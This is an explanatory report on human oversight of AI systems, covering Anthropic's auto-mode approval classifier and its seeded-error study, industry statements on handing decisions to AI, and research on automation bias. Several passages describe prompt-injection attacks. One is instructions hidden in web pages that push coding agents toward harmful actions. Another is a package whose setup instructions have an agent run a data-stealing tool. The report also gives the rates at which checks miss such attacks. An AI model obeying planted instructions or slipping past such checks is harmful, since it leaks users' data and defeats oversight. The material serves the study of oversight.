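Anthropic earns money when customers use its models, and an agent that does not wait for approval can do more work. Anthropic reports that users at businesses that adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before adding them to the main program. Auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, since more productive teams may have adopted it first.

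Anthropic also uses the announcement to promote the product against a competitor. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in content such as web pages could trick coding agents into harmful actions. None of the attacks worked against three Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83% worked against an OpenAI model in the company's coding agent, Codex, which has a similar automated review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of that review, which could change the result.

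Anthropic's claim of a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than users allow them, is a sales argument as well as a research finding. The Decoder reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and OpenAI make similar arguments. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening in the agent's work 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Anthropic also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, so someone still needs to check its results on such tasks.

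Some of Anthropic's customers have moved that check to the end of the work. At Adobe, an agent builds and verifies pricing and promotional web pages, and engineers then review the finished pull requests. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has people review the results in the morning. Reviewing the work before it goes live protects the finished product, but it comes too late if the agent leaks data or deletes files along the way. If each user produces 25% more pull requests, reviewers also have more to read, so approval fatigue could reappear at this stage. Anthropic gives no figures on how many errors these final reviews catch.

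A company that profits from fewer approval requests can still be right that the requests protect few people, but outsiders need a way to check. Anthropic admits that developers test their agents by their own methods, without independent verification. It wants standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to maintain shared benchmarks for how well agents resist hidden instructions and how reliably they signal uncertainty. These benchmarks would not measure how well people watch the agents, which Anthropic's advice to lawmakers depends on.

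### OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's main policy statement puts people in charge of a much earlier decision, whether developers may build more capable AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards at each new threshold of capability before going further, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not yet said where the threshold should lie or how a developer would pass the check.

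This would let humans decide whether developers build the next system. It is compatible with automated review in Codex because it does not govern individual commands. It also addresses a problem that users cannot solve by supervising better. If a model becomes too capable for people to understand what it is doing, a stop button and a clear screen will not help much. However, the plan needs competitors to take part. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to the others.

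Meta puts more weight on the individual user. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments. On this view, people are safer because many of them direct powerful systems of their own. This argument does not address how users would notice their own systems' mistakes, although more people would have to oversee an agent.

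Anthropic objects to compulsory approval but supports other regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory safety testing" the day before Zuckerberg's statement. By mid-July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all argued in writing for regulation of the most capable models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Mandatory testing combined with freedom over how users supervise their agents could reduce risk, but it would also suit large developers, which can afford the tests and whose products would be less attractive if the law made users approve every step.

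### What companies that use AI report

In Anthropic's study, it is usually obvious who oversees the agent, because the programmer who asks for the work also watches it. Responsibility is less clear in many organisations that buy AI. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers already relied on AI in core business processes. Their jobs ranged from customer support to cyber security.

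Ten of the 15 interviewees saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described having to put blind faith in other companies' compliance. Thirteen said that businesses rushed to introduce AI without properly considering or reducing the risks, and thirteen said that explaining a model's behaviour was a key challenge. Interviewees also worried about overreliance on AI without proper safeguards.

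McCormack and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks, so these numbers do not show how common the problems are across industry. But they suggest that Anthropic's standard, a person in a position to monitor and intervene, is hard for an ordinary employer to meet. Staff can't supervise a system well if nobody has told them it is their job, or if they have to take the supplier's word for how it behaves. Three interviewees considered the provider or product developer accountable. If the developer expects the customer to monitor the system, each may assume the other is doing it.

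Employers also disagree about whether a person should approve each action. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. The classifier has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Anthropic chose this example for its announcement, so it may not be typical. In finance, *AI assistants for human overseers?* (Bowie, 2026) reported in October that speakers at a recent Bloomberg event stressed keeping a human in the loop but wondered how long that would last. Both preferences may be sensible, because a bank's mistaken transfer of a customer's money is harder to undo than a programmer's mistake in unreleased code.

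### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The argument in November 2026 was about future systems and much larger decisions. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that, according to sources, a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions said a consensus had formed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep control. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

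Mills also cited Amodei's remark to the *New York Times* in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Supporters of this view argue that if AI can prevent deaths better than any person, it would be irrational or even wrong to refuse, and they often point to self-driving cars. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

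Other executives had already criticised the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he too called "a terrible idea", from letting it complete a particular task. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) lists his examples: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. Amodei described his view on these as mixed. He said more automation could save many lives, but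 companies might need to slow or stop some uses to give workers time to adapt, and to limit how independently AI builds the next generation of AI.

He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him on this point. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

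Amodei's distinction works well for a car and a parliament, but many public decisions fall between them. A classifier that scores one benefits claim completes a task. If every benefits office in the country pays or refuses claims based on its scores, and no official ever reconsiders the threshold, the classifier in effect decides who gets public money. Whether this counts as governing depends on how widely the state uses the system and whether people can still change its rules, neither of which can be determined from the task alone.

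The boundary is also unclear inside Anthropic. Amodei gives writing software as an example of a task, but he might limit AI that builds AI. These activities overlap a great deal at a company whose product is software. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September and was speeding up work on the next model.

Some critics do not accept Amodei's denial. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) objects that nobody voted for companies to replace people with machines, so automating work is at odds with Amodei's appeal to democracy. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) extends the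 criticism to the whole industry, arguing that most AI leaders know a handover is unpopular and a poor solution but have no better plan for superintelligence. The only alternative Mowshowitz considers no worse than a handover is not building superintelligence.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, offers another explanation for why the idea is so common. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that gives his own views and not necessarily the company's, grew out of a lecture at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his argument that people in the industry share an intuition that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said they agree that this is inevitable, not that it is good. If he is right, organisations could hand over control without anyone supporting a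 handover, by automating one task after another, each for a sensible reason.

All the executives had commercial reasons to sound committed to human control. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that its shares fell below their first-day price on the day of the dispute. Some AI leaders also feared that talk of handing over decisions would feed a public backlash. Their companies' products are therefore better evidence than their statements of the role they expect people to play. Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer coding agents in which software, instead of the user, reviews individual actions.

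## What do researchers say is wrong with human oversight rules?

Rules on human oversight generally assume that a person can tell when an AI system is wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption. He wants government agencies to show that their overseers can do the job before using an algorithm for important decisions. Many other researchers agree that overseers often fail, but disagree about why. Better working conditions might be enough if overseers lack time, information or authority, but the law needs a different safeguard if nobody could do the task.

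### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government. They include 23 laws or bills and eight pieces of official guidance. The other ten concern disputed US tools that predict whether criminal defendants will be arrested again, or which children are at risk of neglect or abuse. He sorted the documents by their main requirement for human oversight.

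| What the policy emphasises | Policies | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Even token human involvement can avoid the restriction |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often use their discretion to make outcomes worse |
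| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines the term, and the usual ingredients don't reliably help |

Twelve of the policies in the first group let people ask for human review after an automated decision. Green objects that this relies on people the decision has already harmed to request the review, when they may not know they have that right or have the means to use it.

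He found the documents through searches, news stories and academic articles, so the counts cover prominent policies, not a representative sample. He uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. His criticism therefore applies to the official who reviews a benefits claim, but not to the senior official who can withdraw the system.

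### Can people do the job?

Green's first criticism is that these policies have little evidence behind them. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the US who were given risk scores, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

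Under policies that call for "meaningful" input, overseers should generally have the power to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information themselves. The judges already had the power to disagree. Green cites studies in which explaining an algorithm to people made them trust it more, even when it was wrong. Automation bias also persists when people are trained and explicitly told to check the output.

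This part of the argument rests on evidence, some of which needs interpretation. The racial disparity is a clear failure, but whether judges are wrong to detain more people depends partly on how one weighs a defendant's liberty against the risk of another crime. Green reports an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

Cases like Allegheny County lead some researchers to ask what the successful overseers had that others lacked. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue against dismissing human oversight before anyone has settled what would make it effective. They propose four conditions:

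- **Causal power:** the overseer can change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and what to do about it.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can stay attentive and carry out a decision.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

These conditions help distinguish failures that look alike. The advisers in Poland's job centres had an override button but lacked causal power where managers forbade them to use it. The London officers could reject a match but did not know how often the matches were wrong. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, volume targets gave staff a reason to approve doubtful debt notices. Training might have helped the London officers but would have done little about Robodebt's targets.

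Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder an overseer, and accountability can do both. An official who has to justify decisions may pay more attention. But having to file a report after every override makes it easier to leave a wrong output alone. Green suggests studying a rule requiring staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. The study would need to check whether the rule also discourages correct overrides.

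By these standards, the EU's AI Act covers some conditions better than others. It requires overseers who understand the system and can intervene, but includes little about their intentions. Article 14 also requires that overseers can interpret the system's output, but doesn't mention its input. A benefits official could understand a risk score without knowing that the income figure behind it was six months old. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) adds that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. The deployer controls much of that context, such as the length of the overseer's queue.

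*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to interfaces and job design, but concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or bad intentions from overseeing badly. A more basic limit is that Sterz and colleagues do not say how much power, knowledge or attention is enough, so an office could make a reasonable case that it meets all four conditions and still miss most errors. Their scheme can help explain a poor result, but someone still has to measure the result, as Green demands.

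Researchers do point to one design that has worked in tests. For each case, the system produces a set of possible answers with a known minimum chance of including the right one. The system decides if the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. On certain tasks, this led to more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely. The design works by limiting the person's discretion, which 14 of the policies Green surveyed try to protect.

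### What is the person there to do?

The second flaw, according to Green, is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. They reassure the public and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that this reasoning is self-defeating, because there is no reason to use the score unless it improves sentencing, and it can't do that without changing some sentences. He sees the same confusion in oversight policies generally. Policymakers value algorithms for following rules and people for making exceptions,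 but their policies don't say which should prevail, so nobody can tell whether the oversight has succeeded.

The evidence for this second flaw is thinner. Court rulings and agency statements show that officials cite human oversight when they defend an algorithm, but not that they would have rejected the algorithm without it. Testing that would require comparing governments that have such rules with similar ones that don't. Green also argues that even perfect overseers would lend legitimacy to uses he considers unjust, such as police facial recognition. Whether those uses are unjust is a moral and political judgement, which data on how often overseers catch errors can't settle.

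In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) address the lack of a measure of success in oversight rules. They want lawmakers to decide first why a human should be involved. Otherwise, policymakers can fall into what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". This happens when policymakers see that an algorithm is bad at something, such as understanding context, and add a human to do it without considering how the human and the algorithm will affect each other.

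*Humans in the Loop* distinguishes nine roles, and a person can have several at once. In a corrective role, a person fixes errors, adapts general advice to a particular case or counteracts bias. In a resilience role, they take over or shut the system down in an emergency. In a justificatory role, they give reasons for the decision, and in a dignitary role, they protect the dignity of the person affected. Other roles include providing accountability and slowing the process down.

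Each role needs a different test. Catch rate is a sensible measure for someone who corrects errors, but an emergency backstop should be judged more by how quickly they can stop the system safely. A judge could explain a sentence well to a defendant without predicting crime better than COMPAS. A poor catch rate therefore doesn't show that the judge is useless in every role, which partly answers Green. But Green's objection still applies to a rule whose stated purpose is to prevent harm, such as Article 14. The roles can also conflict. An official who has to give a claimant convincing reasons for a refusal may start defending the score instead of questioning it.

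Crootof and colleagues want regulators to treat the human and the machine as one system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took steps that uncovered the reactor core. Their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core. Before two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing had misled the US aviation regulator about an automated flight-control system, and the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it. In both cases, a rule that required only alert and competent operators would have missed these problems. A regulator would also have needed to examine the displays, the training and the manufacturer.

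### Institutional oversight

Green's remedy has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. This stage starts with "red lines", uses that society should ban however accurate the system is. For other uses, the agency considers how far the decision depends on individual discretion, and whether the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm must have passed rigorous tests for accuracy and fairness, and outsiders must be able to examine its code, data and development.

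A trustworthy algorithm can handle most of the decision-making when a decision needs little discretion. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only to the extent that research shows it improves their decisions.

An agency that wants to combine the two must also test the combination. Researchers would first run quick, cheap laboratory studies of members of the public using the algorithm, then study the professionals who would use it at work. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond to the algorithm, for example by checking whether their overrides differ by race.

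In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves it. Green bases his proposal for local governments on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the US procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and responds to them.

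Existing rules are incomplete. The US budget office's 2025 memorandum requires tests and reviews, but it doesn't require agencies to get public approval or to show that staff can catch a system's errors.

The evidence of human failure strongly supports Green's case for testing overseers before relying on them, but who should bear the burden of proof is more a matter of judgement. He cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than public servants. In such cases, leaving decisions to unaided officials until testing is finished could harm the people those officials misjudge. A cautious agency might accept this harm because it distrusts new systems more than familiar human mistakes.

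Green also offers no evidence that public review would stop bad systems, so by his own standard this safeguard should be tested too. He calls robust public participation in governing algorithms an open challenge. A council may have no more expertise than the agency, and few residents may turn up.

Laux, who co-wrote the analysis of automation bias, supports the demand for evidence but argues that it is harder for an agency to measure whether overseers protect fundamental rights than to count deaths and injuries, because people disagree about what a fair outcome is. Written justifications might therefore suggest more certainty than exists.

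He recommends designing institutions on the assumption that overseers and the people who check them may lack competence or have bad incentives. Auditors could rotate so that they depend less on pleasing one client. Several people could share a decision, and no single institution would hold all the power. People harmed by a decision could appeal, and agencies would publish how well their overseers performed in tests.

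Some of these safeguards have drawbacks. Auditors take their experience with them when they rotate out, and a group can amplify its members' errors instead of correcting them. Laux doubts that the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification would improve accuracy much, because two people are usually too few to benefit from pooling their judgements. If accuracy is the aim, he would add a third person. He expects the safeguards to improve incentives but is less certain about their effect on competence. They would probably do more to address targets like Robodebt's than to help officers who cannot tell a good facial match from a bad one.

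### The tasks that automation leaves to people

Green doubts that training can solve the problem, partly because of a much older argument about industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered processes that a computer runs until something goes wrong and a human operator has to take over. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Those remaining tasks include rare emergencies, which need the most skill, but automation takes away the routine work through which operators used to acquire that skill.

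Skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent years watching a screen may handle an emergency like a beginner, making the process swing above and below the target where a practiced operator would bring it smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. The expert also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency may not allow that much time.

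Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice if an alarm stops working. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because people can record numbers without taking them in.

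Bainbridge also points out that companies install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its work. If human judgement isn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to assess them either. She calls checking the computer "an impossible task".

This last step is weaker than the rest. A system can be more accurate overall and still make mistakes that a less accurate person can spot, if that person has information the system lacks. Suppose a benefits model decides 5% of claims wrongly, mostly because its income data are out of date. An official working alone might get 10% wrong but could still catch many of the model's mistakes by asking for a recent payslip. The objection is much stronger when the official sees only the data the model used.

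The loss of skill is a serious problem in offices as well as plants, though it may take longer to show in offices. The first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have this experience. An official who assessed claims for ten years before the office began using a model may sense that a refusal is odd, while someone hired afterwards may have nothing to compare it with.

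Bainbridge suggested several partial remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. The computer might also have to make decisions in a way and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient. For failures too fast for anyone to handle, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. In proposing institutional oversight, Green raises a similar question about whether governments should use particular algorithms at all.

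In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) describes another way overseers can lose expertise, which simulators would not prevent. Professionals develop judgement partly by consulting and arguing with colleagues, and a confident score or well-written answer from an AI system may make them less likely to do so. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred models that affirmed them.

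Banks therefore thinks good oversight depends on the overseer's relationships with other professionals, developers and the people affected. One benefits official who sees a strange flag may ignore it, but three who discuss their cases may realise that the model keeps flagging people who have just moved house. The developer might know why, and claimants can supply facts missing from the data.

This seems plausible for casework, where people have time to talk, but it wouldn't help a plant operator who has seconds to act. It is also an untested theory of oversight. The study of language models suggests why people might stop asking colleagues, but it did not measure whether overseers who consult each other catch more errors.

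### When checking means doing the work again

A newer objection comes from research on policing. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that the idea of a human in the loop is "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks that general-purpose AI can do. General-purpose AI means models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can direct in ordinary language to do an almost unlimited range of tasks.

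They accept that people can oversee narrow AI, which does one defined job. For example, a risk tool gives an officer a score with a known error rate, and the officer decides whether the score makes sense given everything else they know. Green's evidence is a problem for this part of the argument, because the facial recognition and risk scores that police and judges misjudged were also narrow tools.

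When a language model summarises a case file, it does analytical work that a police officer would otherwise do. To find a mistake in the summary, the officer must either already know the right analysis, in which case they didn't need the summary, or work it out by reading the file, which uses up the time the model saved. The officer can't rely on the model's explanation instead, because models can give convincing reasons that do not reflect how they reached an answer. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force cannot have both the full time saving and meaningful review.

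The argument works only if checking a task takes about as long as doing it. Suppose an officer needs an hour to read a file and summarise it. If checking a model's summary takes 50 minutes, using the model saves only ten minutes, but if checking takes five, the officer saves 55 minutes and can still review the summary properly.

Checking an answer sometimes takes much less work than producing it. Suppose police ask a model to search 10,000 messages for one in which a suspect arranged a meeting. If the model finds one, an officer can read it in a minute. If the model reports that there is no such message, the officer can confirm this only by searching again. The argument therefore holds when the model reports finding nothing, but not when it points to evidence that someone can look at. Summaries combine both cases. Page references let the officer check each stated fact quickly, but they don't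 show what the model left out, such as an alibi, which could matter more than a misquoted sentence.

Software is a counterexample, because programmers can test code automatically. Relins and Birks cite 2025 work by Rein, which found that code by general-purpose models often passed such tests but was unfit for use. Even so, programmers can save time if the tests and the remaining review together take less effort than writing the code, but no such tests exist for case files.

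"Incoherent" is also too strong because a review can be useful without being perfect. Officers leave things out of their own summaries, especially when rushed. If a model and a ten-minute check produced fewer serious omissions than an officer working alone, the police would gain time and safety. An experiment could test whether they would, but Relins and Birks reply that there is no agreed standard for a good summary, which makes the experiment difficult to design.

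Some researchers recommend that police prefer narrow tools where available, and pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can evaluate it for specific police tasks. The case for a pause is strongest for work such as summarising evidence, where omissions are dangerous and take a lot of work to find. It is weaker for searches that only suggest leads, if officers open each result and nobody treats an empty search as proof that there is nothing to find.

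Many policies reserve the closest scrutiny for "high-stakes" uses. Relins and Birks object that the stakes can change after the system has produced its output. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether someone needs protection. The officer who checked it quickly, assuming little depended on it, may never learn how the supervisor used it.

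## How often do human reviewers catch AI errors?

People who review an AI system's work often miss most of its errors, though the share varies widely with the task. The usual measure is the catch rate, the share of errors or dangerous actions that a reviewer detects and stops. In a 2026 experiment with a coding agent, people caught about one dangerous command in seven. Physicians who reviewed a failing heart-sound classifier did little better than chance once all its answers were wrong. In breast screening, however, radiologists who work with AI find more cancers than those who work without it.

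### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic ran the coding experiment before making automated review the default in Claude Code. It was a seeded-error test, in which researchers secretly place known errors among a reviewer's cases to measure how many the reviewer catches. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

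The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while the automated check blocked it in 937 (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue would cause a decline like this, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when each tester would see the command. If hasty testers were more likely to reach 50 requests, their haste would explain some of the drop.

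Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A programmer whose customer database is at risk might read requests more carefully than someone paid to complete a study. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the check in this experiment. A check that blocked every command would have a 100% catch rate but be useless. Likewise, a human tester who refused everything would have looked like a perfect reviewer.

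The 89% also depends on which commands Anthropic chose. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with artificial attacks designed to find its weak points. The check initially missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the main experiment would still have got through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

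### What a second reviewer adds

Anthropic reports that an automated check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused 6 that the check allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 6 more commands than the check alone.

| | People refused | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

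The person and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Having a person review every request would therefore have stopped about six more dangerous commands per thousand.

The gain is small mainly because people caught so few commands overall. But they did even worse on the commands that got past the check, refusing 6 of 116, or 5.2%, compared with 13.6% overall. If people's misses had been unrelated to the check's misses, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, and the combined catch rate would have been 90.5%. Luck alone would produce six or fewer refusals less than 1% of the time.

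Some commands are probably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous. People and classifiers will both flag an instruction to delete a named database but miss a dangerous script that looks harmless. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent, before running the tests, to fetch some files with a tool that secretly steals data. He isn't sure how any version of the check could prevent this. A person would have little reason to refuse the request either, since it looks like routine setup.

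Shared errors were a problem in software engineering long before AI agents. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment on 27 independently developed versions of a program. In a million tests of each, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. The paper applies this lesson to hospitals that want to use a language model as a second reader. Two models can both be 90% accurate, yet one fails on exactly the cases that clinicians get wrong while the other catches the clinicians' mistakes. A hospital can't distinguish between the two models by their accuracy alone.

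They illustrate this with an invented hospital that examines 1,000 cases. The clinicians get 95 wrong and the model gets 75 wrong, with 15 cases in both groups. If the errors were unrelated, about 7 cases would be in both, so the overlap roughly doubles the number of cases that both get wrong. But the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians get wrong, so it is still a useful second reader. The person in Anthropic's experiment added so little because of both the overlap and a low catch rate.

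There is some evidence that a person complements a machine better than another machine would. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases, in which the models' errors were more similar to each other than to the physicians' errors. A company that replaces its human reviewer with a second model may therefore get less extra protection than it would expect from that model's accuracy.

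Anthropic's figures may also overstate how well human review and an automated check work together. The testers reviewed each command without an automated check. Someone who knew that software had already approved a command might look at it less closely, which would push the catch rate below 5.2%.

### Physicians and a failing classifier

Programmers clicking through requests may not be trying very hard. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November, tested 48 people who had to give their own answer in every case. The researchers call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

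Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

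The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors there. Guessing would have caught about half, because there were only two possible answers, so the result is less impressive than it looks beside the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which aims to make people think for themselves before a machine's answer influences them. This group scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first, although the researchers had expected cognitive forcing to help.

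In the group that had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, first answers did not get significantly less accurate over the session, so participants could still hear the difference between a normal and an abnormal heart. They lost accuracy when they saw wrong advice and gave up correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. Participants' confidence in their first answers did fall earlier than their trust in the AI.

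Few of the 48 participants realised that the system was failing, although it went from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 cases. After the experiment, six mentioned its declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did so when asked directly whether anything had changed. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers are expected to be able to notice such anomalies.

Participants also sometimes overruled correct advice. In the first block, this made them nine points less accurate than the advice alone, which was 90% accurate. From the second block on, they did better than the advice but worse than people working without it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. The participants failed to meet one or the other of these standards in every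 block.

The laboratory set-up limits what the trial can show about hospitals. The participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, and nearly half had no professional experience. Everyone got the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results, although the steady accuracy of the first answers is evidence against that. A real malfunction might also be slower or more erratic than the one in the trial. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue and time pressure to make oversight harder in practice.

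The result doesn't rule out every use of an independent first opinion. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their judgement before they see the model's, but would send disagreements to another clinician rather than let the first one decide whether to back down. Schlicker and colleagues did not test that arrangement. The model should also answer without being given the clinician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases from another trial, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first.

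### Overseers with preferences of their own

Preventing discrimination is harder for an overseer than judging the heart-sound recordings, which had right answers, because a single decision rarely reveals discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested how human oversight affects discrimination in a study at the European Commission's research centre with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

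The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game that tested whether they would pay back money. They trained AI models to predict who would do well. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned money according to how one of their choices had performed. Some decided alone. Others had advice from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI, which left both out. The researchers told the participants which kind of AI they had.

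The participants were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the discriminatory advice, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

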